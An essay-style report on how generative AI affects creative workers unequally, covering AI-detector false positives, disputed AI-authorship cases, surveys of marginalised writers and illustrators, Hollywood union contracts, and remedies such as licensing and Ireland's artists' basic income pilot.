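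An AI detector can have the same error rates for everyone and still leave a newcomer who didn't use AI in a worse position. Reimers and Waldfogel found AI in about 40% of ebooks by authors who started after 2022 and about 10% of those by earlier authors. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books from each group with a detector that catches 90% of AI books and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| | Newer authors | Established authors |
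|---|---|---|
| AI books the detector flags | 360 | 90 |
| Human books the detector flags | 6 | 9 |
| Share of flagged authors who are innocent | 1.6% | 9% |

An innocent author has a 1% chance of being flagged in either group. But a flagged established author is more than five times as likely to be innocent as a flagged newcomer, so even without any favouritism, an editor who knows these figures would be readier to believe the established author. The six innocent newcomers would find it harder to convince her. The figures come from ebooks, most of which no editor ever saw, so the gap may be smaller among manuscripts that agents have already chosen.

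Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas, had an agent who vouched for him. Fourteen bidders competed for his first crime novel, and Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won with a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million. The deal had collapsed by 29 July 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agency, Europa Content, had questioned him about AI before selling the book, but later said that parts of his account had changed and that it could no longer substantiate what he had told it.

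Falade said that the story and the writing were his, and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages to prove it. Nobody had established that AI wrote the book. The accusation may be true, since outsiders can't check his evidence or how his account changed. But the case shows the limits of an agent's support. The agency sells other clients' books to the same editors, who will trust its word less if it keeps vouching for an author it has begun to doubt.

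Kathryn O'Connor Mertens offered similar proof after her agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*. She has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Drafts are useful evidence, but a suspicious publisher may object that software can also produce drafts and notes.

The Quebec author Thélyson Orélien already had a publisher and had won a prize when he faced the same accusation in September 2026. His publisher, Boréal, stopped promoting his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* that week, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec publisher halts promotion of book in AI controversy amid new allegations* (2026). In mid-October Boréal said it would keep the book on sale. Orélien denied that AI had written any of the novel. He said he started it in 2017 and finished a draft of more than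 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

Boréal soon changed its mind and ended its relationship with Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). Boréal admitted that it couldn't establish how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed AI use. Orélien's connection with Boréal gained him about a month, whereas Falade lost his deal about two weeks after he had been the most sought-after debut author in America.

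Three disputed cases can't show whether known writers clear their names more easily, especially as none involves a famous novelist whom a publisher investigated and then believed. Established authors do have evidence that newcomers lack, because good books published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show that they can write without a chatbot, though not that they wrote their latest book that way. A long record can also hurt a writer. After the accusation against Orélien, La Presse examined his articles from 2012 to 2014 and alleged that some contained passages from other people's work.

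Private connections can give a writer a witness to how a book was written. Glorieux (2026) reports in *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* that Boréal could not verify the history of Orélien's manuscript from before 12 September 2025, when it arrived. A novelist on her fifth book with the same editor has often discussed the outline and sent early chapters, so the editor has her own dated copies and remembers the changes. A first novelist usually finishes the book before any editor has heard of it. She could send drafts to a writing group or a tutor while writing, but a publisher would have to decide whether to believe people it doesn't know either.

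## Who lacks agents, contacts and union cover

Connections can protect only those experienced workers who have them, and some groups may have fewer than others. A writer can sell fiction for ten years and still have no agent and no editor who would vouch for her. Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024), in *Precarity and Solidarity*, surveyed 137 people who had earned money from fiction. They compared writers who were both queer and disabled with the other respondents, leaving out eight people who had skipped too many questions.

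| | Queer and disabled writers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the group | 54 | 75 |
| Average years of writing experience | 10.3 | 11.75 |
| Median income from writing | $695.50 | $3,000 |
| Write full time | 13% | 26% |
| Expected AI's effects to be very negative | 72% | 52% |

The queer and disabled writers had almost as much experience as the others, but their median income was less than a quarter of the others'. Years of experience are evidently a poor guide to a writer's position in the market.

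Income doesn't measure connections directly, though. Illness can limit a writer's hours regardless of her connections, and the queer and disabled writers were also about six years younger on average. Most of the income gap probably has little to do with AI, since the survey took place in May 2024 and publishing paid poorly long before then.

The sample also limits what the comparison can show. Lamb and colleagues advertised in writers' online groups and on the social media account of the first author, who is openly queer and disabled, and word spread from there. As a result, 63% of respondents were LGBTQ+, compared with 12% in an Authors Guild survey. People recruited through one network may have similar careers, so the gap could be larger or smaller among all fiction writers. In the Authors Guild survey, full-time LGBTQ+ writers earned more than average, while full-time disabled writers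 earned less.

The queer and disabled writers' greater pessimism about AI isn't evidence that they lost more, either. They were about as likely as the other group to say their own careers had become easier over the past five years, and were gloomier mainly about the industry as a whole.

### What the writers said about publishers

Lamb and colleagues analysed the written answers of 16 queer and disabled writers in detail. Several described publishers as cautious buyers who drop authors after weak sales. One thought that traditional publishing "seems to want to bet on established writers", and another said that even brilliant authors "get abandoned if they waver in profit".

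The only individual protection these writers mentioned was *momentum*, Lamb and colleagues' term for the tendency of one success to make the next easier. Momentum comes largely from public reputation, and writers who had it still felt insecure. Some also feared that readers would avoid unknown writers because any of them might be a machine.

Marginalised writers can have strong connections. One respondent writes furry fiction, a genre about animal characters with human traits, and is a small publisher in that "very devoted subculture". This brought contacts with other authors and publishers, but the writer admitted that "go become a furry" was not practical advice for most people.

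Writers who refuse AI can lose some of the few openings they have. One respondent avoided publishers that used AI covers, though this made it even harder to get published. Another wanted a contract that kept AI out of a book's production and promotion, and accepted that asking for one might end a career in traditional publishing. Writers without an agent also have to negotiate AI clauses alone, and an experienced literary agent told Lamb and colleagues that these clauses were a point of contention in most book contracts in her genre.

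### Marginalised illustrators, women and freelancers

In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others, according to 新京报. Overall, 46% of respondents had lost work, which implies that about 42% of respondents, or some 230 people, considered themselves marginalised. A gap of 24 percentage points between groups of that size would very rarely arise by chance alone.

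Illustrators who receive many enquiries have more chances to lose at least one job to AI. If marginalised illustrators receive fewer enquiries, they should be less likely to report a loss, which makes their higher rate of reported losses more striking. But someone who already expects AI to do great harm may be quicker to blame it when a client stops calling.

British research on other creative workers found uneven effects too. The CREAATIF project brought together universities and unions, including the Society of Authors and the actors' union Equity. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Key Findings*, AI was disproportionately affecting freelancers and self-employed people. Women also reported more negative effects than men.

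*Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of women and 16% of men in the project's survey said AI had reduced their ability to choose how, when and where to work. AI had improved innovation in their creative work for 17% of women and 31% of men. These answers describe working conditions, so they don't show that women lost more commissions than men.

Survey respondents of different ages reported different problems, with no simple divide between beginners and veterans. People aged 31 to 40 were the most likely to say AI had reduced their opportunities to learn and progress (39%, against an average of 25%). Among those aged 41 to 50, 72% felt that other people valued their work less. Respondents aged 30 and under were the most likely to find their work more meaningful because of AI, but also the most likely to say it had harmed their health and wellbeing.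 The survey probably missed people who had failed to find any creative work.

### Who can afford to keep going?

Money from family can keep an artist in the trade long enough to build contacts. Katell and colleagues quote a government skills report in which 28% of creative freelancers said they could not stay in the sector without support from a spouse or partner with a steady income. An illustrator without such a partner may have to leave after one bad year, before her contacts have become regular clients.

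AI could put creative workers without family money at a further disadvantage by taking the side jobs that support them. *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2026) describes a meeting of writers, publishers and policymakers at which a participant cited research on comics makers. It found that 12% had lost work to AI and another 24% suspected that they had. They had usually lost freelance jobs that paid for their comics. The meeting heard that if this continued, only people who could support themselves would be left making art.

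Class differences in creative work are much older than generative AI. *Social Mobility and 'Openness' in Creative Occupations since the 1970s* (Brook et al., 2022) found that the share of British creative workers from working-class families had roughly halved since the 1970s, mainly because the working class itself had shrunk. People from middle-class families had a large advantage throughout. A lack of working-class illustrators today is therefore not a sign that AI has driven them out, though AI may now be removing one of the ways they used to enter the field.

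Money also affects who can experiment with AI. More than half of creatives now use it, but adoption is higher among those who can "afford to take the risk", according to a survey reported in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026). If AI helps some freelancers compete, those with savings may benefit first.

### Connections, kinds of work or reporting?

Weaker connections could plausibly explain the gap among illustrators. An illustrator with few regular clients depends on enquiries from strangers, who have no loyalty to her and may be more willing to try AI. The Association of Illustrators could test this by comparing marginalised and other illustrators who earn the same share of their income from repeat clients. If the gap nearly disappeared, connections would probably explain most of it.

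Marginalised illustrators may instead do different kinds of work, and losses vary widely between creative trades. In the CREAATIF survey, 86% of people in translation and language services said AI had reduced their job security, compared with 68% of all respondents. Illustrators who mostly draw for advertising or sell cheap portraits online could likewise lose more work than others, even with excellent contacts.

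Discrimination can affect what kind of work people do. Jiang and colleagues point out that freelance art may be more accessible than salaried employment to disabled people and others whom employers treat unfairly. About two-thirds of the artists in their survey were LGBTQ+ and a quarter were disabled, though recruiting through social media may have inflated both shares. An artist who struggles to get any other job will find it harder to turn down a client who offers half the usual fee to repair an AI image.

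Some of the gap probably also comes from differences in reporting, since the queer and disabled fiction writers were much more negative about AI. But most illustrators of every kind dislike AI, so people would have to interpret a lost job very differently for that to turn 36% into 60%. The gap is good evidence that AI's effects are unequal, but much weaker evidence that a lack of connections is the cause.

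### What Hollywood's writers won

People without powerful contacts can sometimes get protection by bargaining together. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of allied unions, negotiates a single contract with the main film and television companies. Its members went on strike for five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won several rules about it.

Under the 2023 contract, AI can't count as a writer, and text it produces can't reduce a human writer's credit. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft has to tell her that AI produced it, and can't use the draft as a reason to pay her the lower rate for a rewrite. The studio can't make her use AI, though she may choose to if the studio agrees. The Guild kept the right to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, as DLA Piper (2023) explains, but the contract did not settle whether such training was allowed.

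The rule about rewrites prevents what has already happened to translators, who now often correct machine output for less than they earned from translating. Some fiction writers told Lamb and colleagues they feared publishers would likewise pay novelists less to correct machine-written drafts. A novelist can refuse such a job, but she has no contract that stops the publisher from offering it to someone else.

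In April 2026, WGA members approved a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps any 2023 terms the two sides did not amend, according to the WGA's summary. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that studios must now notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' scripts to train AI. Without this rule, the Guild might not learn of a deal in time to object.

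American film and television actors approved their own four-year contract in June. Their union's leaders say it protects them against synthetic actors, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Agencies had refused to represent the AI actress Tilly Norwood "right now" and may later change their minds, but a contract can bind studios for years.

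The writers' contract sets rules for writing that a studio pays a person to do. It doesn't guarantee anyone a job, since a studio can still make fewer programmes. It covers only companies that have signed it, so a screenwriter who writes advertising copy between scripts has no protection from it for that work.

### Why can't illustrators do the same?

American law treats screenwriters as employees, even if they work for a different studio every year, and the studio owns the copyright in their scripts. A novelist normally keeps her copyright and sells a publisher the right to use it, which makes her an independent business. Competition law lets employees bargain together over pay, but independent businesses that agree on a minimum price risk a lawsuit for price-fixing. Freelance illustrators usually count as independent businesses too, so they run this risk if they agree never to draw a book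 cover for less than $1,000.

The rules differ in Britain, where Equity negotiates minimum terms for actors, many of whom are self-employed. But even if the law allowed illustrators to bargain collectively, they would have less power than Hollywood screenwriters. Nearly all Hollywood screenwriting falls under one contract with a limited number of companies, so a strike can stop production. Illustrators sell to thousands of publishers, shops and small businesses, and a client whose usual illustrator went on strike could hire someone abroad or use AI.

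Some visual artists work in unionised trades such as animation. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 38% worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% were members of a labour organisation. About a quarter of those who answered thought AI had reduced the power of such organisations, and almost nobody thought AI had increased it.

Fiction writers who can't strike have used public embarrassment instead. In 2024 the science fiction publisher Angry Robot announced it would use AI to help assess manuscripts during an open submission period. Writers objected on social media, and the publisher dropped the plan in less than a week. Lamb and colleagues regard such backlash as a way for people without bargaining rights to protect their livelihoods. Every writer who submitted a manuscript benefited, including those with no agent or previous sales. But protests work only when someone learns about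 the plan, and one writer in the study said Angry Robot promised nothing about later submission periods.

### Do union terms favour people already inside?

In the 1980s the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed the *insider-outsider theory*. They argued that people with jobs can push for pay and protection that make employers less willing to hire anyone new. Outsiders might accept worse terms to get in, but they have no say in the negotiations.

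Suppose a production company has $120,000 to spend on writers and the minimum fee is $40,000, so it can hire three. Most of the WGA's minimum rates will rise by about 10.5% in total during the new contract, which would bring the fee to $44,200. The company could then hire only two writers on the same budget, and it would probably drop the one it knew least. The AI rules could have a similar effect, since a beginner might have been willing to rewrite an AI draft cheaply in return for a first credit.

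The example exaggerates the problem if budgets rise with inflation. An increase of 10.5% over four years is only about 2.5% a year, so the real cost of a writer may hardly change. But some of the gains clearly go to people who already have work. The Guild's leaders called restoring the health plan their "most significant accomplishment", according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. To qualify for the plan, a writer has to earn enough from jobs the contract covers. Newcomers also can't vote on the terms, and turnout among those who can vote is sometimes low. Only about 19% of eligible actors took part in their union's vote.

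Unions usually argue that minimum terms help beginners most. A famous screenwriter has an agent who can get her far more than the minimum, while a writer on her first job may have nothing else to rely on. The WGA's contract covers writers from that first job. The WGA says its 2026 contract also expands protection against free work. Studios can more easily demand free work from people who need to make a good impression.

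The 2023 contract may have created some openings for beginners. Polygon reported that it set minimum staff numbers for *writers' rooms*, the teams that plan and write television series. A showrunner (the writer in charge of a series) who has to hire more people might take on a beginner, although she could also hire people she already knows.

The unions' reply is convincing for newcomers who have found a job at a company that has signed the contract, but less convincing for people still looking for one. Comparing the number of first-time writers before and after 2023 wouldn't settle the argument, because Hollywood was cutting production for other reasons. The insider-outsider theory explains little about illustrators and novelists, because hardly any of them, new or experienced, have a collective contract.

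### Which remedies would reach a beginner?

Many creative workers want AI companies to ask permission and pay for the work they train on. Under *collective licensing*, an organisation would sell permission on behalf of many artists and share out the money. Canada has similar arrangements for library loans and university photocopying. Some researchers have proposed paying writers according to how much their work contributes to an AI model's output.

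A licensing scheme would pay people for work they have already made. If it paid £100 per published book, an author with 20 books would get £2,000 and a writer still looking for her first publisher would get nothing. Payments based on sales or influence would favour established authors even more. Licensing may be fair compensation for copying, but it would do little to make up for the jobs that beginners don't get.

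Licensing also may not appeal to the people it is meant to help. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors the chance to license their books to an AI company for several thousand dollars, shared between author and publisher. Lamb and colleagues cautiously supported voluntary deals like this, but suspected that most of the fiction writers in their survey would refuse them.

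Creators want credit for their work as well as money. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation. They cite earlier research in which creative workers were willing to give up some payment to have their names on their work. A visible credit could be worth more to a newcomer than a small fee, because it might lead a client to her. But AI models are trained on so many works that a name in a list of training data probably wouldn't bring her any commissions.

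A paid apprenticeship gives a beginner an income, practice and colleagues who can recommend her later. It also removes the advantage of people who can afford to work unpaid. But an apprentice needs an employer, and creative businesses are among the least likely to plan staff training, according to the skills report that Katell and colleagues quote. Apprenticeships therefore suit design agencies and film studios better than book illustrators who work alone. Britain's flexi-job apprenticeships, which let a trainee move between employers, could help where projects are short. A trainee illustrator might spend three months each with a publisher, a magazine and a games studio, and meet an art director at each.

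Open submission periods let writers approach a publisher without an agent, but they are easy to flood with AI text. Some magazines have received up to 1,000 poor AI-generated submissions while they were open, according to Lamb and colleagues, and at least one gave AI as a reason for closing. As Angry Robot's abandoned plan shows, a publisher that invites everyone to submit has to find some way to sort the manuscripts. It could pay extra readers or draw lots to decide which ones to read in full. A lottery would reject some good books unread, but it wouldn't favour people with contacts.

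In 2022, Ireland began a pilot scheme that paid 2,000 artists a basic income of €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year, whatever else they earned. The government chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, so a well-connected novelist had no better chance than an unknown one. Applicants had to show that they were working artists, though people who had recently finished training could apply through a separate route. Someone teaching herself to illustrate, with no qualifications or paid work, would have found it harder to qualify.

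Random selection also made the scheme unusually easy to evaluate, because artists who missed out were similar to those who got the money. Recipients spent more time on their art and less on other jobs. In an evaluation for the government, the consultancy Alma Economics (2025) estimated that society gained €1.39 for every €1 the pilot cost. Most of this gain was the estimated value of artists' improved wellbeing. The estimate doesn't mean that artists earned €1.39 more for each euro, or that the government recovered its money in taxes.

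The evaluation didn't test whether a basic income protects artists from AI. A basic income could replace the rent money that beginners used to earn from small jobs and let them refuse badly paid work fixing AI images. But those small jobs also introduced some beginners to people who hired them again. An illustrator who receives €325 a week still has to find an art director who might hire her repeatedly, though she has more time to look.
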